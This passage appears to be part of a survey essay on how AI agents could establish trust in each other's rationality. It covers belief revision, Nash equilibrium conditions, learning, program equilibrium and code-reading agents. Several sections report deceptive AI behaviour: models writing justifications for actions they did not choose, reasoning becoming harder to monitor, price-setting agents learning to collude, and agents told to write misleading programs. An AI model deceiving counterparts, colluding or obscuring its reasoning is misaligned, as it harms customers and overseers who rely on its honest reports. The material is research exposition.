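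In van Benthem's game, Ann may not need the claims. If both agents start with a probability of 0.8 that the other is rational, and this is common knowledge, they already exceed the 3/4 that common p-belief requires there. The sceptic argues that this prior confidence must have come from somewhere other than the announcements.

Ann would learn more from a message that a faulty agent is unlikely to produce. Suppose she gives Bob new games and asks which strategies are dominated. If a rational agent always answers correctly and a faulty one does so half the time, independently, three correct answers raise her probability that he is rational from 0.8 to 0.97. The same worry about independence applies, since a fault may show up only in certain games. A competent deceiver would also pass every test, so the answers are evidence of Bob's ability to reason but not of his honesty. She might learn more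 by inspecting his source code or a trace of his reasoning.

### Updating on a fallible source

Ann can trust Bob partially. Logicians model this with soft updates. Each agent ranks the worlds it considers possible by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible ones. A soft update makes some worlds less plausible without ruling them out. Pacuit distinguishes two such updates, a conservative upgrade for a trusted source and a radical upgrade for a strongly trusted one.

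A conservative upgrade moves the most plausible worlds where the statement is true to the top of the ranking and leaves the others in their old order. A radical upgrade moves every world where the statement is true above every world where it is false.

Suppose Ann thinks c is Bob's most plausible action, then b, then a, and she hears that he won't play c.

| Update | Ann's ranking afterwards | What she believes if she then rules out b |
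|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | b, a (c is gone) | Bob plays a |
| Radical upgrade | b, a, c | Bob plays a |
| Conservative upgrade | b, c, a | Bob plays c |

All three updates lead Ann to believe at first that Bob plays b. The conservative upgrade changes her belief only tentatively, so she goes back to expecting c as soon as she learns that Bob doesn't play b. The radical upgrade gives the same results as the public announcement in this table, but it keeps c in the model. If Bob does play c, Ann can then change her mind, whereas after a public announcement she would have no world left that fits what she sees.

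Repeated public announcements must eventually stop having an effect in a finite model, because there are only finitely many worlds to remove. Soft updates remove no worlds and only change how plausible each is relative to the others, so they can go on changing that ranking forever.

Pacuit gives an example with three worlds, which can stand for Bob's three actions. Suppose Bob plays a, and Ann ranks his actions a, b, c from most to least plausible. A strongly trusted source tells her that Bob plays either a or whichever of b and c she finds less plausible. This is true, since he plays a. The less plausible of the two is c, so a radical upgrade moves c above b and the ranking becomes a, c, b. When the source repeats the sentence, it is still true, but the less plausible action is now b, so the upgrade moves b back above c. This restores Ann's first ranking, and the cycle continues for as long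 as the source keeps repeating the sentence.

Throughout the cycle, Ann believes that Bob plays a. She changes only her conditional belief about what he would be doing if he weren't. Pacuit reports a result by Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets that any sequence of truthful radical upgrades eventually settles all of an agent's plain beliefs, even if its conditional beliefs never settle.

The result requires every statement to be true when the source makes it. A source that alternates between "Bob plays a" and "Bob doesn't play a" can keep Ann's plain beliefs changing forever. The kind of update also matters. In his lectures, Pacuit takes the game in which Ann's u weakly dominates d and describes a sequence of updates that let players suspend judgement between equally good options. The players come to favour u and then Bob's l, but their reasons disappear in turn. After four updates, all four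 outcomes are as plausible as they were at the start.

Radical upgrades can do much of what announcements do if rationality means avoiding actions that are strictly dominated given what one believes. In van Benthem's three-by-three game, four upgrades make (d, a) the most plausible of the nine worlds. If Ann and Bob have picked d and a, they then have common belief that both are rational. Unlike common knowledge, common belief can be false. Pacuit defines it by following chains of worlds that the agents find most plausible, and the actual world need not be on any of them.

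A false common belief in Bob's rationality requires Bob to be wrong about himself. For example, he might have misread the payoffs of c, so that both agents are confident he chose well. If Bob is lying, he doesn't believe his own claim, so there is no common belief in his rationality, though Ann mistakenly believes there is. She can't tell either case from one where Bob is rational and honest, because she has received the same messages in all three. Fallible sources can therefore lead agents to a common belief in rationality, but they can't guarantee that it is true or even that everyone holds it.

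### Corrupted reports among language models

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, September 2026) examines how language models respond when some public reports don't reflect what the speakers chose. Groups of agents played a stag hunt for up to four rounds. The experiment used seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and every agent in a group ran on the same model.

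A hunt succeeded if enough agents chose stag. Each stag hunter earned 4 if the hunt succeeded and nothing if it failed, while hare always earned 2. The agents spoke in a fixed order, and each posted its action, its confidence and a one-sentence justification to a transcript that all later speakers could read. Each agent was instructed to consider what the others had reported and whether it trusted them.

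In each group, the experimenters picked some agents at random to corrupt. Whenever one of these agents chose stag, the program changed its choice to hare, and vice versa. It also prompted the same model to write a new justification that fitted the changed choice. The other agents didn't know how many agents were corrupted, or which ones.

The main results come from groups of five in which at least three had to hunt stag. Liu and colleagues measured success both from the agents' original choices and from the actions after the program changed them.

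| Corrupted agents | Success by original choices | Success by changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 77.8% | 12.3% |

Most of the collapse comes directly from the program flipping the agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and the program flips four of them, only one stag hunter is left. The agents' own willingness to cooperate fell much less, partly because stag can be the better choice even when each of the others is more likely than not to choose hare. If each of the others hunts stag independently with the same probability, an agent does better with stag once that probability exceeds about 0.39.

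The agents did seem to respond to the transcript. An agent that had seen only stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that had seen only hare reports. A simple threshold rule predicted the honest agents' choices better from the visible reports than from the hidden original choices when three or four agents were corrupted, but the reverse was true when one or two were. Across all settings, rules based on the public reports matched between 83% and 85% of honest choices, though only about 62% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are correlations, and Liu and colleagues warn that they don't show what the models believed or whom they trusted.

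The program changed both the report and the action that counted, so a corrupted report of "hare" correctly described what the agent ended up doing. An agent trying to predict whether the hunt would succeed was therefore right to take such reports seriously, and these results are not evidence that language models are gullible.

The reports were misleading about how the agents had reasoned. A reader of the transcript of a heavily corrupted group would conclude that most members had decided against cooperating, when most had usually decided to cooperate. The justifications wouldn't have corrected this impression, because the program had a model write each one to fit the changed action. This supports the sceptics on a narrow point, that the stated reason for a choice may not be the real one. For the marketplace log, it suggests that agents could learn to predict one another's behaviour from public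 reports and still be wrong about one another's rationality.

The experiment also had no matching five-agent groups without corruption, so it doesn't show how much the first corrupted agent changed the others' choices. Liu and colleagues leave for future work a test of only false messages. In that test, the transcript would show a changed action, but the original action would still count.

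## The view that common knowledge of rationality is not needed

An agent that can predict what its partner will do may not need to know why. If Ann knows that Bob will play *a* in van Benthem's three-by-three game, she should play *d*, whether Bob chose *a* by reasoning or by accident. On this view, agents can choose well without common knowledge of rationality, and the useful question is where their predictions come from.

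### Knowing what the other player expects

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, first observe that if all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each is playing a best reply to the rest. This holds even if no player knows that any other is rational.

In their example, two players earn 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose D, and nothing otherwise. Ann and Bob both choose D, and each is certain that the other will. But Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob considers her equally likely to choose C or D. If he does, he would expect 1 from C and only 0.5 from D, so choosing D would be irrational. Ann's doubt about Bob's rationality doesn't affect her choice, because she is certain he will choose D either way.

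Players rarely know each other's actions in advance, so the main theorem concerns conjectures. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities it assigns to the others' possible actions. If two players, Ann and Bob, have mutual knowledge of the payoffs, of their rationality and of both conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Knowing something here means assigning it probability 1. In this equilibrium, every action that Bob thinks Ann might play is a best reply to what she expects of him, and vice versa.

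To prove this, suppose Bob thinks that Ann might play some action. He knows her payoffs, what she expects of him, and that she is rational. The action must therefore be a best reply to her expectation, since otherwise he would give it no probability. Ann can reason about Bob in the same way.

In van Benthem's game, elimination needed three levels of knowledge of rationality. This theorem needs only one, because it also assumes that the players know each other's conjectures. Suppose Bob were certain that Ann will play e. Ann would know this and know that he is rational, so she would expect him to play a, his best reply to e. Bob would know that she expects a and that she is rational. Since e earns her nothing against a, he could not expect her to play e. The only conjectures consistent with the theorem's assumptions are that Ann plays d and Bob plays a.

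It is not obvious how one agent could know what another expects, but Aumann and Brandenburger give an example. A car salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and a customer who knows those statistics knows what he expects of her. Aumann and Brandenburger don't want to make too much of this example, but it suits a marketplace for AI agents rather well, because the operator could publish how often agents have chosen each action. The agents would then base their predictions on past behaviour, and nobody would have to make claims about rationality.

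### Three or more players

With more than two players, Aumann and Brandenburger still require only mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge. The players must also have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because they have different information.

One of their examples shows why mutual knowledge of the conjectures is not enough. Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the two match, and Bob wins if they don't. Carol can take a safe 2 or bet on a match, which earns her 3 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. In the game's only equilibrium, Ann and Bob independently show heads or tails with equal probability. Carol would expect 1.5 from the bet, so she takes the safe 2.

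Now suppose Carol's information suggests that Ann and Bob will match with probability 3/4, although she still thinks each of them equally likely to show heads or tails. She expects 2.25 from the bet and takes it. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a model in which this happens even though the players have a common prior, common knowledge of rationality and mutual knowledge of all the conjectures. Such cases remain possible however many further levels of knowledge about the conjectures one adds, unless the conjectures are common knowledge.

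*Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality* (Polak, 1997) shows that Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions imply common knowledge of rationality in games of complete information, where the payoffs are common knowledge. With three or more players, this is because payoffs and conjectures are both common knowledge, so everyone can work out which actions are best replies to those conjectures, and the players expect only such actions of one another.

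This reasoning doesn't cover two players who have only mutual knowledge of their conjectures. Ann can know what Bob expects and still think he is wrong about what she expects. She may then believe that he considers her irrational, even though the theorem's conditions hold. So two agents can meet those conditions without common knowledge of rationality, but in a larger group with published payoffs, the conditions imply it.

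In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul review justifications of Nash equilibrium that rely on these weaker conditions and find them unsatisfying, partly because they doubt the assumption of a common prior. That assumption is especially doubtful for AI agents from different developers, since nothing in their training ensures that they would agree if they had the same information.

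### A shared standard of plausibility

In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) start from rules rather than conjectures. Each rule picks out a set of plausible actions for each player, both in the original game and in every smaller game formed by deleting actions. Brandl and Brandt then examine what follows if such a rule meets two conditions.

The first is that no plausible action is strictly dominated, even by a lottery, in the game where the rule calls it plausible. This condition concerns each player separately. The second, called inheritance, is that plausible actions remain plausible when implausible ones are discarded. Let f(S, T) be the plausible actions when Ann can choose from the set S and Bob from the set T. Inheritance then requires, for any smaller sets S′ and T′, that

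if f(S, T) ⊆ (S′, T′), then f(S, T) ⊆ f(S′, T′)

These conditions are enough to solve van Benthem's game. Bob's c is strictly dominated, so it is not plausible, and discarding it leaves a smaller game that contains every plausible action. By inheritance, any action that is plausible in the full game is also plausible in the smaller one. But d dominates f in the smaller game, so f is not plausible in either game. The same argument rules out b and then e, leaving (d, a).

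Brandl and Brandt prove that in every finite two-player game, any rule that meets both conditions selects only rationalizable actions, and the most permissive such rule selects all of them. Inheritance thus replaces the assumption of common knowledge of rationality that Bernheim and Pearce used.

Many sensible-looking rules violate inheritance. Suppose Bob pays Ann the amounts below, and each player assumes that the other chooses at random.

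| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| **First row** | 1 | 2 |
| **Second row** | 4 | −2 |

Ann expects 1.5 from the first row and 1 from the second, so she picks the first. Bob expects to pay 2.5 in the first column and nothing in the second, so he picks the second. If we then discard Ann's implausible second row, Bob should switch to the first column and pay 1 instead of 2. His second column was plausible only because he thought Ann might choose a row that she would not choose.

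It is debatable whether inheritance is a weaker assumption than common knowledge of rationality. Brandl and Brandt interpret it as something the players mutually understand. In the example above, Ann rejects f because c is implausible for Bob, and c is implausible because a rational Bob would not play it. If Ann suspected that Bob was faulty, she would have no reason to apply the rule to him. Inheritance replaces an assumption about what players know about each other with an assumption that they share a standard. Developers could agree on a standard more easily than they could verify one another's agents, but Ann would still need evidence that Bob follows it.

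Brandl and Brandt also consider a stronger form of rationality, in which a single belief has to justify all of a player's plausible actions. In rationalizability, a different belief can justify each action. Under the stronger form, the plausible actions in almost all two-player games are those that the players use in some Nash equilibrium. Almost every zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, so the rule has only one possible answer there. It identifies which actions the players might use, but not how often. The result doesn't extend directly to three or more players because, much as in Carol's case, beliefs about several opponents can be correlated.

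### Learning to drop bad strategies

Agents that meet repeatedly can go through the same elimination without modeling each other. Bob finds that c always earns him less than a would have, so he stops playing it. Ann's f now does worse than d in every round, so she drops it. Bob then drops b, and Ann drops e, in the same way. Neither agent has to know the other's payoffs, or even that there is another agent.

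Milgrom and Roberts (1991), in *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games*, proved that if every player learns adaptively, play eventually stays within the strategies that survive iterated elimination. They count a player as learning adaptively if it eventually abandons strategies that do badly against whatever the others have been playing since some earlier date.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, extend this to a broad class of algorithms. They call an action δ-dominated if some alternative would have done strictly better in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the rounds so far. An agent is domination-avoiding if it learns to almost never play such actions. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, in the long run, the expected fraction of rounds in which the agent plays δ-dominated actions is at most ε.

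They prove that in any finite game, with any number of players, the share of rounds in which anyone plays a strategy removed by iterated elimination tends to zero if all the players are domination-avoiding. As in van Benthem's models, only a single strategy counts as dominating another, not a lottery over strategies.

The theorem gives no rate of learning, and learning can be slow. Suppose Ann and Bob play van Benthem's game and can see what each of their actions would have earned. Each player uses its remaining actions equally often, and drops an action once that action has done at least as well as some alternative in no more than 5% of rounds. Neither player drops an action in the first 100 rounds.

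| Action dropped | Better alternative | Replies against which the dropped action did at least as well | Approximate round |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | a | none | 100 |
| f | d | c | 670 |
| b | a | f | 4,400 |
| e | d | b and c | 45,000 |

Each step happens only once the rounds that favoured the old action have become a small share of the total. These learners are deliberately crude, and agents that gave more weight to recent rounds would finish sooner. Even so, the announcements reached the same cell in four rounds.

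### A pricing game

Nisan and Zerah apply their theorem to two sellers who repeatedly set prices. The sellers have the same costs and their products are equally good. A cheaper product attracts more customers but not all of them. With prices p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of demand is

x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + x₀), where xᵢ = e^(μ(quality − pᵢ))

Here μ measures how sensitive customers are to price, and x₀ reflects how attractive it is to buy nothing. If the sellers choose from a finite list of prices with gaps of at most ε between neighboring prices, and the list extends from below the competitive equilibrium price to above it, elimination removes every price more than 2ε away from the equilibrium. Domination-avoiding sellers therefore set prices within 2ε of it in almost all rounds.

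In one standard version of this game, quality is 2, cost is 1, μ is 4 and x₀ is 1. The competitive price is then about 1.47, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is about 1.92. If the sellers can change prices in steps of 0.01, they will almost always charge between 1.45 and 1.49 in the long run.

Not every reasonable learner is domination-avoiding. A common standard for learning algorithms is that no single fixed action would have done noticeably better on average in hindsight. Nisan and Zerah show that sellers who meet this standard can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a version of the game where customers must buy from one of them.

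Foresight matters more for AI agents. Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates an action's future rewards as well as its immediate one. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in 2020, sellers that used it typically captured about 70% of the extra profit available from collusion. Such a seller can learn that cutting its price leads to a price war. Nisan and Zerah regard the exclusion of "sufficiently clever" agents as the main limitation of their class of agents.

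A seller that keeps its price high to avoid a price war is acting rationally in the repeated game, where its strategy can depend on what happened before. Elimination would remove that price if the game were played only once. Learning therefore reproduces elimination reliably only among agents that don't look ahead.

### Whether a learner can find the second round

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) seems to contradict these results. A Markov decision process is the usual model of a single learner. In each state the learner picks an action, and the state and action determine its expected reward and the probability of each next state. An agent in a game can treat the other players as part of the environment, but Garrido-Merchán points out that the model is correct only while their behaviour stays fixed, so it fails when they are learning too.

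He argues that such an agent can find the first round of elimination from its own rewards, because a dominated action does worse whatever the others do. He claims that it cannot find the second round, because that round depends on the others having completed the first, which is "information about their reasoning rather than about their play".

His example doesn't test this claim. In it, each player has an action that is best whatever the other does, so both players can find theirs in the first round. Van Benthem's game is a better test because Ann has no dominated action until Bob drops c. Once he does, she can see from her rewards that f is consistently worse than d. She needs to know what Bob plays, but she doesn't need to know why he plays it. Garrido-Merchán's argument is therefore mistaken as a general claim about learning in repeated games, and Nisan and Zerah's theorem contradicts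 it.

The two papers disagree partly because they apply different tests. Garrido-Merchán lets a learner delete an action that has done worse against every opposing policy the learner has observed. If Bob played c for a while, f did better than d during that time, so f never meets this test. Nisan and Zerah require only that f has done worse in almost every round, and early exceptions matter less as play continues.

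The argument is correct for a game played once. If Ann has never seen Bob play, she cannot learn from her rewards that he will avoid c, so she has to consider his incentives. The argument also holds if she has practised only against opponents that choose at random, because they keep playing c, so f remains useful against them.

Even after long experience, Ann hasn't learned why Bob avoids c, as she would have from reasoning. Suppose the operator announces new payoffs that make c Bob's best action whatever she does. If she understood why he had avoided c, she would switch to f at once, but if she had learned only from her rewards, she would keep playing d until f had done better for long enough to change her mind.

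### Where experience runs out

An agent that meets a partner only once can sometimes rely on experience with similar partners. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, in *Learning and equilibrium* (2009), consider players who meet a series of randomly chosen, anonymous opponents. If they see each opponent's full strategy after every round, fairly simple learning rules perform well, and play can settle only at an equilibrium. If they don't, as in games with several moves, play can settle somewhere other than an equilibrium, because players never learn what an opponent would have done at a point the game didn't reach.

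A marketplace log could record the actions that agents need to see, but it helps only if new partners behave like the old ones. Agents can learn little from it about a partner from an unfamiliar developer, or one that has just been retrained. Learning also requires mistakes. Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022) point out that rational learners may deliberately play dominated strategies to find out how opponents respond, and may still lack the data to rule out a strategy that opponents never use. Agents can tolerate such experiments when a bad round loses them 1, but perhaps not when it loses them 20.

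Games in which many strategies survive are harder still. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob's heads-or-tails game without Carol, each action is the best reply to something the other player might do. Garrido-Merchán notes that an algorithm that only deletes bad actions can therefore never solve it. Domination-avoiding agents could play this game, or Battle of the Sexes, in almost any way without contradicting Nisan and Zerah's theorem.

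Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions, and the stronger form of Brandl and Brandt's, do lead to an equilibrium in such games, but they may not determine which one. In the earlier game where players earn 2 each from matching on C and 1 each from matching on D, Brandl and Brandt's conditions allow three equilibria. The players may both choose C, both choose D, or each consider both actions plausible and give the other a one-third probability of choosing C. Brandl and Brandt leave the choice among these to convention. Common knowledge of rationality wouldn't settle it either, just as it didn't in Battle of the Sexes.

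## What agents can check about each other's reasoning

If Bob's claim to be rational proves little, Ann may be able to check his past play, his written reasoning, the code or weights that produce his choices, or the strategy he has settled on. The views described so far differ mainly on how much she can learn from these checks.

### Past play and stated reasoning

Bob's past play in van Benthem's three-by-three game can show Ann that he avoids c, but not why he does. Unfamiliar games are a better test of his reasoning. Suppose Bob plays five new games, and in each he has three actions, only one of which survives iterated elimination. An agent that picked at random would choose the surviving action all five times with probability 1/243. A perfect record would be good evidence that Bob can do the elimination, provided that shortcuts such as assuming that the opponent plays at random would not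 also lead him to the surviving actions.

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose Ann reads that Bob compared a with c row by row and found that a always earns him more. She can check this argument, but she could have worked it out from the matrix herself. She needs to know whether the argument led to Bob's choice, and she can't learn that by checking that it is valid.

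Some evidence suggests that the written steps affect the answers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve language models the source code of strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Ten of the models were tested both with and without instructions to reason step by step, and they were more accurate with the instructions. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40% to 80%. Writing out the steps evidently helped the models reach their answers, but the steps may have left out other influences on those answers.

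A model can also write reasons for a choice it didn't make. In the stag hunt experiment by Liu and colleagues, models wrote justifications for actions that the program had switched. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that reasoning had become harder to monitor in its model GPT-6 Astra, so agents can't assume that better models' reasoning will be easier to check.

If Ann can run Bob's model herself, she can use a sharper test, which is to change a step in the written reasoning, let the model continue from there, and see whether its choice changes. If the choice never changes, the step probably didn't determine it.

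### Programs that read each other

A program's code produces its choice, whereas an agent's written reasoning may only describe that choice. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) imagined players who exchange complete descriptions of their programs before a game. Tennenholtz (2004) worked out what such players could achieve in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that can read the other programs before it picks an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others kept theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

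In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection earns each 1. Suppose Ann and Bob both submit the same program, here called the copy-matcher, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate and each earns 2. If Ann submitted anything else, Bob's program would defect and she would earn at most 1. The same is true for Bob, so neither player can gain by changing programs, even though they play only once.

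The players now play a different game, in which they choose among programs. If only three programs are available, the payoffs are as follows, with Ann's first.

| | Bob: always cooperate | Bob: always defect | Bob: copy-matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: always cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann: always defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: copy-matcher** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Van Benthem's theorem applies to this matrix too. The program that always cooperates is strictly dominated, so the first announcement of weak rationality removes it for both players. Four worlds remain, and later announcements remove none. In one of these, both players submit the copy-matcher and cooperate, whereas in the original game a single announcement left only mutual defection.

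Cooperation is strictly dominated in the original game because Ann can switch to defection without affecting what Bob does. But if Bob's program reads hers, switching programs may also change his action. An announcement about actions would therefore use the wrong payoff matrix, and agents that can read each other's code have to eliminate dominated programs instead.

When agents can read each other's code, more outcomes are possible in equilibrium, but the agents still need a way to settle on the same one. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any expected payoffs that the players could get by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others cannot stop it from earning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that amount is 1. If both players cooperate with probability q, each has an expected payoff of 1 + q, so for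 every value from 1 to 2, some program equilibrium gives both players that expected payoff.

The copy-matcher is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a second program that differs from it only by an irrelevant comment. Because their texts don't match, the two programs defect against each other. Developers who write their agents separately would almost never produce identical text.

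### Proofs instead of identical text

Ann's program could avoid this problem by predicting what Bob's program will do. But if each program simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

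Each FairBot's action depends on a proof about the other's, so it isn't obvious what two of them will do. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, if one can prove in a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic that a statement is true if it is provable in that system, then one can prove the statement itself in that system.

Let A be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's cooperates with Ann's.

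1. Ann's program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so A is true if B is provable. In the same way, B is true if A is provable.
2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. One can carry out steps 1 and 2 inside the formal system. It is therefore provable that "A and B" is true if it is provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Both programs find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate.

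This works even if the programs use different programming languages and, within limits, different formal systems. It also works if the programs search only proofs up to a maximum length, as long as that maximum is large enough. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that everything provable in FairBot's formal system is true. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states this assumption in its version of the derivation.

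FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Binmore had argued that rational players should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

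No program can do best against every opponent, because someone could write an opponent that cooperates with all programs except that one. Barasz and colleagues studied a narrower class of programs, and even there they found no satisfactory standard by which PrudentBot would be optimal.

Proofs partly answer the sceptics. Bob could publish his program on the marketplace log, together with a proof that it never plays c. Ann could check the proof without trusting him, and she would know that every other competent reader of the log could check it too. This would give her a much better reason to discard column c than a "yes" from Bob. The proof would not show that his program avoids c by reasoning, but the first round of elimination requires only that it avoid c.

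Agents that read each other's programs still have to know that the published program is the one that will play. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of their setup, and say the computations might be far too long to carry out. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

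### Programs that nobody can check

Ann cannot have a general test that correctly determines, for every program, whether it behaves rationally. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 rules this out. If a property concerns only what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

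No test can correctly identify rational behaviour in every program. Suppose Bob's program runs some other program M until it stops, ignores the result, and then plays a, which is a reasonable choice. If M runs forever, Bob never chooses at all. A test that always recognised rational behaviour could therefore be used to determine whether M stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

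Reading an opponent's code doesn't guarantee good play either. In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini (1990) models players as Turing machines (idealised computers) and proves that none of them always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. According to Anderlini, this is because it isn't always possible to decide whether a player is rational.

For example, suppose Ann's program for playing matching pennies is meant to read any opponent's code and show the same side of the coin as that opponent. Bob can write a program that runs hers on its own code and then shows the opposite side, so any answer her program gives will be wrong.

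In repeated games, even finding a best reply can be hard. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame start with players limited to very simple machines. Such a player always has a best reply that a simple machine could carry out, but finding it may take a more powerful machine. They show that this kind of gap remains even when players can be Turing machines.

These results concern methods that must work for every possible program, but the marketplace's operator could accept only programs that are easy to check. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program in it stops. The operator could also set a time limit and assign a default action to any program that exceeds it. Ann could then run Bob's program on the published matrix and see what it does, although she couldn't try every matrix that might come up later.

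Language models are harder to check. A model's weights and prompt together determine how likely each answer is, but the weights are billions of numbers, and Ann can't read them to find out whether they include a rule against dominated actions. If she had the weights, she could run the model as often as she liked. Suppose she began by considering every frequency of rejecting c equally likely, as in the earlier example of copies. If the model then rejected c in all of 98 runs, she would expect it to do so again on the next run with probability 0.99. That figure would apply only to the prompt she had tested.

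### Language models that write and read programs

Developers could avoid the problem of unreadable weights by having a language model write a short program that plays for it. Other agents would then need to understand only the program.

The models that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested were fairly good at this. The 239 strategies came from a public library. To check that the models weren't just recognising familiar names, the researchers removed the comments, hid the names of the strategies, and in the hardest version replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with only the comments and strategy names removed, and 84% of the time in the hardest version. The models did worse on programs that chose partly at random.

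These models were old by late 2026, so the scores probably understate what newer ones can do. But people wrote these strategies to play well, not to mislead a reader. An agent with something to hide could write code that is much harder to understand.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair met ten times, and after the first meeting, each agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous meeting before playing again. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. According to GPT-4o, which judged the programs, only the agents told to deceive often wrote misleading ones. Those agents did not earn much more than their opponents.

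After the first meeting, the programs inspected the opponent's code much less and relied more on how the opponent had played. The agents themselves kept reacting to the opponent's previous program. In later meetings, GPT-4o classed only about 10% of their responses as unrelated to it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate how a population of such agents would change if the more successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could end up entirely cooperative or entirely deceptive, so readable code didn't ensure that honest agents would win. The experiments also assumed that agents always see the real code, which a marketplace would have to guarantee.

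### Knowing a strategy and having common knowledge of it

If the check succeeds and Bob learns Ann's strategy, Ann may not know that he has learned it, and this can affect what she should do. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) separate these levels of knowledge by listing who knows what about whom. For instance, the entry "Ann, Bob, Ann" means that Ann knows that Bob knows her strategy. Her strategy is common knowledge between them if the list contains every such entry, of any length.

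They illustrate the difference with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players have to lay down cards in order, starting with a 1, and can give only a few hints. In a simplified version, Ann sees that Bob has a 1 and Carol has a 2. If she tells Bob about his 1, he will play it. She could instead tell Carol about her 2 and rely on Bob to work out that he must have a 1, so that one hint would get both cards played.

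Bob can work this out if he knows that Ann gives Carol this hint only when he has a 1. If he doesn't know her strategy, he learns nothing about his own card from the hint. Ann also has to know that he knows her strategy, or she can't be sure the hint will work. So this move requires two levels of knowledge, but not common knowledge.

Sierra Miranda and Studer's second example does require common knowledge. It is common knowledge that Ann has the number 0 and Bob has the number 1. They must agree on one of the numbers, which here means that the choice must become common knowledge. Ann's strategy is to choose the smaller number, and she doesn't announce her choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that her choice of 0 is common knowledge exactly when her strategy is. If Bob doesn't know her strategy, he doesn't know what she chose. If he knows it but she doesn't know that he does, she doesn't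 know that he knows her choice, and the same holds at every further level.

The conclusion that agents need common knowledge of strategies to reach agreement holds only if Ann doesn't announce her choice. If she posted "0" on a log that both were certain to read, her choice would become common knowledge without Bob knowing how she made it. Publishing her strategy is more useful when she will face many decisions and can't announce each one.

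### Who observes whom

In a larger group, some agents may be able to see others' strategies without being seen themselves. In *Who Observes Whom*, FayazBakhsh and Fazli (2026) model this as a network in which a link from Ann to Bob means that she observes his strategy, including any probabilities he uses. They assume common knowledge of the payoffs, the network and the players' rationality, so their results show what observation adds to common knowledge of rationality, not how agents could acquire that knowledge.

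Without links, the players can rule out only what iterated elimination with lotteries removes. If everyone observes everyone, the only possible outcomes are Nash equilibria. Adding a link never makes more outcomes possible.

In a two-player game where the only link is Ann observing Bob, the strategies Bob can play are exactly those he plays in some Nash equilibrium. Bob knows that Ann sees his strategy and plays a best reply to it, so his belief about her must be some mixture of best replies to his actual strategy. That mixture is itself a best reply to his strategy, and his strategy must be a best reply to the mixture, so the two form a Nash equilibrium.

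In Battle of the Sexes, announcing rationality removed none of the four worlds. But if Ann can see where Bob is going, and he doesn't choose at random, she goes there too, which removes the two worlds where they go to different places.

The observer remains freer than the player she observes, as this game from FayazBakhsh and Fazli's paper shows.

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays T** | 2.5, 2 | 0, 3 |
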